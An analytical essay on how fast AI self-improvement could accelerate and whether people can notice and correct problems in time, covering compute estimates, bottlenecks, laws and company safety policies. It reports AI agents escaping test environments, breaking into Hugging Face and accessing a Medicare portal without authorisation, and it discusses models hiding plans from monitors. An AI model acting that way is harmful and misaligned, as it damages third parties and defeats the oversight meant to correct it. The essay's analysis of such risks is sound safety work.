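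Davidson has estimated how long AI software would take to double in efficiency once AI does all the research, in a calculation that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. If 20,000 good researchers now achieve a doubling every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that a doubling would be a hundred times harder by the time AI could do all the work, so it would take 4 million researcher-years. A company that had trained such an AI with 10^32 calculations over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training chips. Dividing the work among those copies gives a doubling time of about two weeks, though Davidson put it at about a month. The calculation assumes that the hundred-millionth copy is as useful as the first. Davidson and Houlden's later model includes a penalty for parallel work and a limit on how far software can improve.

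Nobody knows r well. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from past rates of improvement that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and keep accelerating without additional chips. 80,000 Hours thinks r could be below 1 but sees a good chance that it is higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. Both growth rates are rough, so an estimate this close to the threshold can't show whether r is above or below it.

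### One training run, millions of researchers

Davidson's best-known argument that smooth progress can be fast is a short post from 2023, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on Planned Obsolescence. He agreed that AI progress had been continuous and fairly predictable, and he didn't expect the trend to break. He still thought that AI could go from the level of a human expert at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year. His reason was that training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just finished training can run an enormous number of copies. The calculation goes like this:

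1. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10^25 calculations. Over four months, or about ten million seconds, that is 3 × 10^18 a second.
2. GPT-4 needs about 10^12 calculations for each pass, which produces one token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The training chips could therefore produce three million tokens a second.
3. At ten tokens a second for each task, they could work on 300,000 tasks at once.
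4. Suppose GPT-5 has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-4 and learns from ten times as much data, and GPT-6 repeats the step. Each generation then takes a hundred times more compute to train but only ten times more to run, so the number of parallel tasks grows tenfold each time, to three million and then thirty million.
5. Suppose also that GPT-6 is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, with ten tokens worth one second of that person's thought. If OpenAI has 300 such researchers, thirty million copies multiply its research workforce 100,000-fold.

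The chips wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate copies of GPT-4, but Davidson pointed out that each copy can handle many tasks at once. A company could also run a million AIs at ten times human speed instead of ten million at human speed.

The fourth step has held up worst. Under Davidson's assumption, GPT-6 would need 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra appeared three and a half years after GPT-4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the leading models, it rose about 280-fold in that time. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take until around the end of 2028. If parameters and data had shared the 280-fold growth equally, the training chips could run about 17 times as many tasks as in 2023, or five million.

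The human workforce has grown too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Two years at that rate would turn 300 researchers into 1,200 to 2,700, and adding five million AIs would then multiply the workforce by roughly 2,000 to 4,000. However, Davidson's calculation leaves out a gain that would raise the multiple. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AIs a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts a much smaller increase of around a hundredfold, with each leading company's effective workforce growing from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

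The supposition in the fifth step hasn't come true yet. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents still failed on more than half of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Millions of copies of a model that fails that often are much more useful for work that a computer can check than for deciding what to work on.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why the effect could still seem to arrive all at once. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. If human effort starts at 100 and grows 4% a year, AI effort that starts at 1 and grows 500 times faster multiplies by 21 each year. Total effort then rises 24% in the first year, from 101 to 125, and more than quadruples in the second, to 549. Christiano allowed for this in 2021, when he said that progress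 would change speed somewhat rapidly when AI's contribution overtakes people's.

### Davidson's forecasts

Davidson doesn't expect the whole workforce to appear in one step, because less capable AI would speed up research first. He modelled that longer process in a January 2023 report. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the model ranks AIs by effective compute. Davidson thought that AI able to do every job would need between ten and a billion times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of jobs, and most likely about ten thousand times. In his median scenario, the compute of the largest AI grows about tenfold a year at first. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase would take four years, a little longer than the three he forecast.

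The bigger effect comes afterwards. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AI that could do nearly all cognitive work as well as a professional would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. He therefore expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within a year, and perhaps within a month.

The model put AI that can do every job in 2043, and assumed that investors would realize how important AI is around 2034. In 2023, Scott Alexander already thought 2034 was far too late. The acceleration is less sensitive to the inputs than the dates are. Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible values for its sixteen main inputs and fifty additional ones. When Alexander changed the inputs in an interactive version, most changes moved the dates but not the shape of the curve. To prevent an explosion, he had to set the bottlenecks or the penalty for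 parallel work to extreme values, or choose the preset labelled "conservative", and he couldn't tell which other inputs in that preset were responsible.

By March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Davidson's best guess was that once AI could do AI research, three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and that ten years might. In the page's example, a company starts with ten million AI workers, and each year's progress lets the same chips run three times as many. Three years of progress in twelve months would give the company about 270 million workers, all smarter than the original ten million. A three-hundredfold warning distance that takes 25 months to cross at the normal speed would take about eight months at three times that speed and two and a half months at ten times.

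His more recent paper with Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), also models research outside software. Better AI speeds up several kinds of research, and the extra economic output pays for more of it. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. As with Christiano's series, only the early part of such a curve could be realistic, but the result suggests that modest automation elsewhere can help keep a software feedback loop going.

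### The limits set by experiments and chips

The main objection to Davidson's numbers is that research needs chips as well as researchers, because an idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. Thirty million AI researchers would produce far more ideas than the company could test, and they would also need chips to run on.

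Davidson's model includes this problem through a number called ρ, which measures how far plentiful workers can make up for a shortage of something else. A much simplified version has only two inputs, labour and compute, with equal weight:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute, and extra workers keep adding output. Davidson chose −0.5, the value he thought fitted the most similar parts of the economy. The table shows how much research output grows if the workforce expands while compute stays the same.

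| Growth in the workforce | Growth in output, ρ = 0 | Growth in output, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3,000-fold | 55-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 100,000-fold | 316-fold | 4.0-fold |

With the stronger bottleneck, research output can never grow more than fourfold, however many AIs join. The size of the workforce then hardly matters, and neither do the errors in Davidson's 2023 calculation. Even so, if algorithms improve threefold a year now, research at four times the speed would improve them about 81-fold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, a three-hundredfold warning distance would take about eleven months to cross, less than half the usual time.

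Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the bottleneck. They consider two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new AI from scratch and the compute that experiments require. Better algorithms have always reduced the compute needed for both training and experiments, so as AI improves, the same chips could run more experiments and finish training runs sooner. In the formula, this would have the same effect as growth in compute.

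Their answer works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that many improvements need scale to work. In an extreme version of this idea, ability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100 and algorithms at 50, ability is 5,000. Improving the algorithms to 100 doubles it to 10,000, but improving them to 1,000 adds nothing more without more compute. An explosion could still happen if companies have favored methods that suit large models because they expected more chips, and would find other methods if the chips stopped coming.

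Nobody has run the test that would settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much staff and computing power research teams get. They also suggest a much cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the people, twice the chips, or both. An earlier attempt to estimate the answer from prices and spending was inconclusive.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models, which are slow and expensive to test.

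For the same reason, an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI getting much better at algorithms, mathematics and code but improving only slowly at messier work. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automated AI research won't produce a general superintelligence inside a data centre, because nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and the only source is slow and costly work in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a narrow system might discover something with wide uses, such as a way for AI to learn quickly from very few examples.

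More chips would relieve the bottleneck, and AI companies with growing revenue can buy them. That loop depends on factories and power stations, so it would probably be slower. 80,000 Hours reports that people who think the chip loop matters most expect the change to take five to twenty years, compared with three to twelve months for the software loop. Local opposition could slow it further. Developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the US in the first three months of 2026.

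Bottlenecks would make people safer only if they took effect before AI became dangerous. A growth spurt that ended after a hundredfold improvement would look in hindsight like AI progress running into its limits, but it would already have crossed a thirtyfold warning distance. Even an acceleration limited to coding would include skills useful for breaking into computers.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

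Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI's help with research is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers and check whether the result is greater than 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points, so a tenfold improvement adds about 15 points. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

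To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies then found no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain.

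Even 9% is probably too high. The authors believe the staff exaggerated, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% a point. Researchers' work is also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one study of model training estimated, a fourfold gain in people's work raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

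The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and their formula gives a different threshold for each. The table uses their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
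| 3-fold (the main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (including later training and tools) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would be enough, and AI progress would already be accelerating on its own. This result requires accepting both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own view of their productivity. Under every other combination of estimates, the loop isn't strong enough yet.

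But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. The authors expect a pattern like this because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of them described the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

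Figures from the companies also suggest a stronger feedback loop. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding tool. Anthropic's engineers add about eight times as many lines of code a day as they did in 2024. Christiano's definition was meant to exclude this kind of gain, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. By April 2026, Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing at that rate.

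The evidence on whether AI can do research alone is more mixed. On narrow optimisation problems, the newest models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Naam finds that AI handles only about 16 minutes of real work at 80% reliability. This weakens the case for an AI workforce, because a researcher who has to check everything an assistant does gets less from each new assistant. Low reliability matters less where a computer can check the results.

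In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR asked forecasters for the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was answering a different question, and he works for a company that is trying to build such a system.

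METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 looks like the first doubling in Christiano's series, though extra chips or catching up with rivals could also have raised the pace. If AI's help with research is the cause, and the next doublings take six months and then three, capabilities should be advancing four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 by about April 2027 and eight times as fast by July. If the pace is still about double at the end of 2027, limits on experiments and chips would be the most likely reason.

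## How long it takes to notice a problem and correct it

Whether an acceleration like this is dangerous depends on how quickly people can respond. The earlier comparison of warning distances used a guess that people need two years and nine months to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. Laws, company policies and incidents since 2021 provide enough dates to check that guess.

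The noticing stage ends when somebody who could do something about the problem sees a sign of it. Understanding ends when they know the cause and how serious it is. Deciding ends when people with authority choose a response, and acting ends when the response works everywhere it has to. The times usually add up, so making one stage instant saves only the time that stage used to take. People may also have to repeat the later stages if a fix fails. If each fix has an even chance of working, they will need two attempts on average, which doubles the average time spent after noticing.

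### Eighty months for a European law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These makers must manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week before the deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

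The last column of the table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year throughout.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law comes into force | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months | 210-fold |
| High-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months | 5,300-fold |
| High-risk duties, new date | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months | 46,000-fold |
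| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months | 130,000-fold |

The EU took 40 months to decide on its law, and acting on it will take another 40. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute takes about 4.6 years to grow 38,000-fold, the longest warning distance considered earlier. Even with that much warning, a law on the EU's schedule would arrive about two years too late.

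Lawmakers can be quicker than this. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and these took effect in August 2025. That response took two years and nine months, exactly as long as the guess. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rose about 84-fold in that time. But the legislators were unusual in already having a suitable bill to amend, and they would have needed longer without one.

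Some steps take a fixed time however urgent the problem is. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. During the pandemic, its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A month's delay matters little if AI improves tenfold a year, since effective compute grows by only about a fifth in that time. It matters far more if research has sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of technological change happening in ten, which they compare to technology advancing at its usual speed while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that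 a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

### Fifty-five days inside one company

Companies can act much faster than legislatures once somebody takes a problem seriously. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

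| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents probe Hugging Face from hijacked accounts | 59 before |
| 26 May | OpenAI staff know that agents have reached the open internet | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 11 July | The breach begins | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service it uses for training | 9 after |
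| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its agents were responsible | 10 after |

OpenAI was slower to correct the problem than to notice it. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team had seen the models get onto the internet by 26 May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity and judged that the test didn't need to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the shutdown to 20 July, 55 days after the team's discovery. The breach had already happened 46 days after that discovery, and the shutdown was triggered by a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

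Hindsight makes the early signs look more obvious than they were. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led it to respond sooner, but the dates don't show how many other alerts its staff rightly dismissed.

The pace of AI progress had little to do with this failure. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by about a third in 46 days, so on the general trend the breach needed an AI only slightly better than the one that gave the warning. The agents' speed mattered more. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. A safety committee that meets weekly would have heard about it afterwards, whether AI was improving twofold or a hundredfold a year.

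People outside the company usually learned much later. The probing of 13 May came to wider attention in September, when an independent researcher found traces of it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers thought the activity went further than its August report had described. In June, AI agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the access on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on the date in June. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would increase by 60% to 90% in that time. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In these cases the delay in noticing came before all the other delays, because a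 government can't begin to understand a problem it hasn't been told about.

### Rules that make the decision in advance

On 27 June the default was to continue the test, so somebody had to be persuaded to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed the default for possible breaches of its most important security limits. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the teams on call can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The same judgement that took 55 days in the summer should now take no more than about an hour. But this limit applies only to activity the monitors detect, and before the breach OpenAI's monitoring left out many runs in which models used tools.

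A standing rule also sped up a bigger decision. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was already pausing internal work that fell short of its stricter security requirements, and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's safety framework required this, so executives didn't first have to debate whether to respond.

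Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied the idea to testing. The first version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from later tuning or better tools. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model was dangerous and aimed for a sixfold margin, in effect choosing its own warning distance. The table shows how many months effective compute takes to grow by each amount.

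| Rise in effective compute | At 5-fold growth a year | At 10-fold | At 15-fold | At 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (one testing interval) | 10.3 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 6-fold (the safety margin) | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.5-fold (what remains of the margin after a full interval) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Suppose a model only just fails to trigger a test. If Anthropic waited for a fourfold rise before testing again, the next test would leave a 1.5-fold rise before the danger level. At tenfold growth a year, that is about two months, which is very little time to understand the result, agree on safeguards and build them. Testing every three months gave better protection, because at the same growth rate the warning would come with about six months left. It was the stricter rule at any growth rate below 256-fold a year, which is a fourfold rise every three months. In October 2024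 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, which made the two rules equally strict at sixteenfold growth a year, close to Greenblatt's estimate of the actual rate.

One advantage of tying tests to compute is that faster progress doesn't reduce the number of tests. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute fits four tests into a three-hundredfold warning distance, whether AI crosses that distance in two years or two months. Regular testing covers noticing a problem, but the other three stages still take calendar time.

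In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which it intends to publish every three to six months. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute rises 3.9-fold in six months, so the longest gap between reports is nearly the same as the old testing interval. But a fixed number of months covers more progress when progress speeds up. If effective compute keeps up with the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in October, it will rise fifteenfold in six months.

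Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge settled the decision in advance, when nobody was in a hurry, whereas executives would now have to decide in the middle of a race, when a pause would set them back most. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival overtakes it, which is a real difficulty for any promise that binds only one company.

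### Covid and the expectation of alarm

All these delays might shrink if people were frightened enough. In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and probably everyone was "already freaking out". His view is reassuring largely because it expects people to be alarmed by then, since weaker systems help only if people react to them.

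Yudkowsky gave Covid as a counterexample, describing it as a smooth process that came in fairly predictable waves. He said that everyone could see the danger, yet in September 2021 the FDA was still working at its leisurely pace, and countries weren't scrambling to build vaccine factories now that the rich ones had most of their doses. He thought Christiano was imagining a public made up of people like Christiano. As Yudkowsky and Christiano record, he granted that the world was in a sense freaking out about Covid, but said politicians weren't even discussing the things a worried expert would do at once. He added that his objection was to the essay's picture of society and had no bearing on whether takeoff would be hard or soft.

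Covid is a more mixed example than he suggested. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, and companies had vaccines ready in under a year, when it usually takes closer to ten. But the same governments also kept to their usual notice periods and committee dates. Because they took drastic steps that nobody had expected and skipped easy, obvious ones, it is hard to predict which kind they would take in response to a given warning about AI.

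Christiano and Yudkowsky also described an alarmed world differently. Christiano said that by "things get crazy" he meant something like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and speculative rises in the value of AI companies. Yudkowsky pictured many people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, while nobody could say so in public.

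Christiano has been closer than Yudkowsky on spending. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, though general spending on AI isn't the same as spending on automating research. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect silence. In the summer of 2026, about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly argued for slowing down.

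People became very alarmed only after AI agents had broken into a real company. METR's public chart had shown time horizons climbing for years without any comparable reaction. That fits Yudkowsky's view of smooth growth. People who respond to incidents and ignore trends start correcting problems later than they could have by acting on the charts.

Governments have also mostly behaved as he predicted. The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible for the breach. The breach didn't stop the postponement, though officials had been preparing it for months and the postponed duties mainly concern matters like hiring and credit. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks after the disclosure, and that other US states asked it to preserve documents. An investigation is part of understanding a problem, and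 any new rules would come later.

Yudkowsky underestimated the companies. He expected them to welcome an AI's early good behaviour, and he listed the possibility that they would get scared and back off under "death with unrealistic amounts of dignity". The 2026 case was different because the agents were breaking rules rather than cunningly following them, but OpenAI did back off. It resumed training after pauses of only weeks, though, which fits his forecast that somebody would continue anyway.

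### How much slowing would be enough

The argument that smooth progress is too fast assumes that nobody slows AI down. OpenAI's pauses show that this assumption can be wrong, though so far they have slowed AI only slightly. On 18 August, the company announced the first, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training and evaluation continued.

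The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If those dates are right, OpenAI paused within about a day of the incident, compared with 55 days in the summer. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the delay 18 days. This is probably a misprint, since the other reports give the 20th. Either way, a second escape two months after the first shutdown shows that the first round of fixes was not enough.

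Together the pauses lasted 25 days. If all progress had stopped during them, which overstates their effect, a company whose effective compute would have grown tenfold in the year would have grown it about 8.5-fold, and every warning distance would have taken 25 days longer to cross.

Holding back a finished model is different from pausing training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed both among the company's ways of setting the pace. It cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI had held back, and acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow down releases. Delaying a release protects customers from a model that may not be safe. But unless training also stops, it doesn't give the company more time before it has something more dangerous in its own laboratory. A delay also leaves outsiders looking for signs of trouble in an older system.

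In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei aims for a longer delay of an extra year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and then cooperating globally. A hundredfold warning distance takes two years to cover at tenfold growth a year. Adding one year means slowing growth to about 4.6-fold a year, and adding two means slowing it to about 3.2-fold. Developers could come close to the second figure by no longer making their training runs bigger, because if algorithms alone kept improving threefold a year, a hundredfold gain would take just over four years. But this depends on AI not speeding up the work on algorithms, which the companies are trying to make it do.

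A delay of this size could, in some cases, determine whether people have enough time to respond. With a thirtyfold warning distance and tenfold growth, people who need two years and nine months have only eighteen months. One extra year would still leave them three months short, while two would give them nine months to spare.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, wants a much longer delay. His group's "AI 2040" is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story, in which the US and China agree to make their AI research highly transparent to each other and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. That spreads about four years of progress over fourteen. Effective compute that would otherwise have grown tenfold a year would have to grow slightly less than twofold a year. Ten extra years would be enough time even for a law as slow as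 the EU's.

In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he regretted that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious rules at home should come first and would make a deal more likely. American hawks argue that the US can't restrain itself until China does the same. Kokotajlo was encouraged by the employees' letter and by OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsing it. In the letter, the employees ask for governments to be able to slow AI down and to coordinate this with other countries. Building that ability early would shorten the acting stage later, even if no government ever used it.

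The main obstacle is the American government. In late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The US and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI, so an agreement between them is conceivable, but talks fall far short of the mutual inspection that "AI 2040" requires. For now, only the companies are slowing AI down, and each can stop doing so whenever a rival gets ahead.

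### What AI can speed up

AI can also speed up correction. OpenAI already relies on AI for monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. The company estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. During the September pause, it also had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training, and says the agents found no escape route that they could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. But NDTV reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had found several more vulnerabilities.

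This kind of help is most useful in the first two stages. If AI cuts noticing from three months to almost nothing and understanding from six months to one, while deciding and acting still take a year each, the total falls from 33 months to 25. At tenfold growth a year, a three-hundredfold warning distance gives people 30 months, which is enough time with AI's help but not without it. A thirtyfold distance gives them only 18 months, so they would still be seven months late. Even a perfect monitor wouldn't let them finish in time, because deciding and acting alone take two years.

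OpenAI wrote in September that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it couldn't assume its safety work would keep up. Its monitors work best when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning, so a model that left out its plan to cheat would be harder to catch. An AI good enough to fix most security problems might also be good enough to hide the one that mattered most, which would make it a poor choice for finding that problem.

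Deciding is the hardest stage to hand over to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that good decisions would still be limited by how fast people think and by institutions' schedules. They recommend building AI tools for negotiation and advice now, and removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use them. This preparation has to start before a warning arrives, because an agency may need a year to approve new software.

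## What each camp concluded, and whether continuity was the reason

People who expect smooth AI progress and people who expect a jump have given very different advice about how to prepare. They disagree about whether researchers can improve alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) by trial and error, and about whether one project will dominate the world. They also disagree about whether governments will respond in time, whether today's safety research will apply to later systems, and whether building powerful AI soon is safer. Both camps usually base their advice on continuity or the lack of it, but much of the advice depends instead on the speed of progress, or on facts that have little to do with either.

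### Changing one property at a time

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Sammy Martin compares two takeoffs that last about equally long, one with a leap in ability and one without. Advice that suits only one of them depends on whether progress is continuous. Suppose AI improves a thousandfold over three years. It could improve tenfold each year, or it could hardly improve for 35 months and then make the whole gain in the last month. Developers could test each model before building a slightly stronger one only in the smooth case, but a government that needs four years to pass a law would be too late in both.

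We can check whether advice depends on speed by keeping progress smooth and changing how long it takes. If the same thousandfold gain took ten years, the government would have its law with six years to spare. The table applies both comparisons to the main conclusions, along with one about whether AI systems will resemble each other.

| Conclusion from a jump | Conclusion from smooth progress | What it mostly depends on | Reason |
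|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers must solve alignment in advance | Researchers can improve alignment by trial and error | Continuity, then speed | Trial and error needs a weaker AI with the same problem, and enough time to learn from it |
| The first powerful AI has to be right | Later AIs can make up for faults in the first | How alike the AIs are | A fault that every AI shares leaves no sound AI to correct it |
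| Work on present systems won't transfer | Work on present systems will transfer | How much later AI resembles present AI | A new kind of AI can join a smooth trend |
| One project will dominate | Many projects will compete | How much progress the leader makes by itself, and speed | A lead in shared progress shrinks as progress speeds up |
| Governments will act too late | Governments will have time to act | Speed | Laws take years on any trend |
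| Building sooner only brings the danger closer | Building sooner is safer | Unused computing power and the number of developers | Smooth progress is what people hope to gain by building sooner |

### Alignment by trial and error

Martin's own example is supervision, in which weaker AIs check the work of a stronger one. He thinks this will probably fail if there is a big jump, because the supervisors would be too far behind. If progress were smooth, it could work even in a very fast takeoff, since there would always be an AI only slightly weaker than the newest. Smooth progress therefore favours methods that improve each AI with help from the one before, while a jump favours teaching an AI the whole of human values before it becomes powerful.

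Suppose an AI can supervise another with at most three times its effective compute. To increase effective compute 300-fold, developers would then need a little over five such steps. At the recent rate of fifteenfold growth a year, the increase would take about 25 months, or nearly five months per step. If AI research ran ten times faster, each step would last about two weeks. If a single jump covered the whole increase, developers would get no intermediate steps, even if the jump came after twenty years of little progress. Continuity therefore gives developers more chances to correct mistakes, but faster progress shortens each one.

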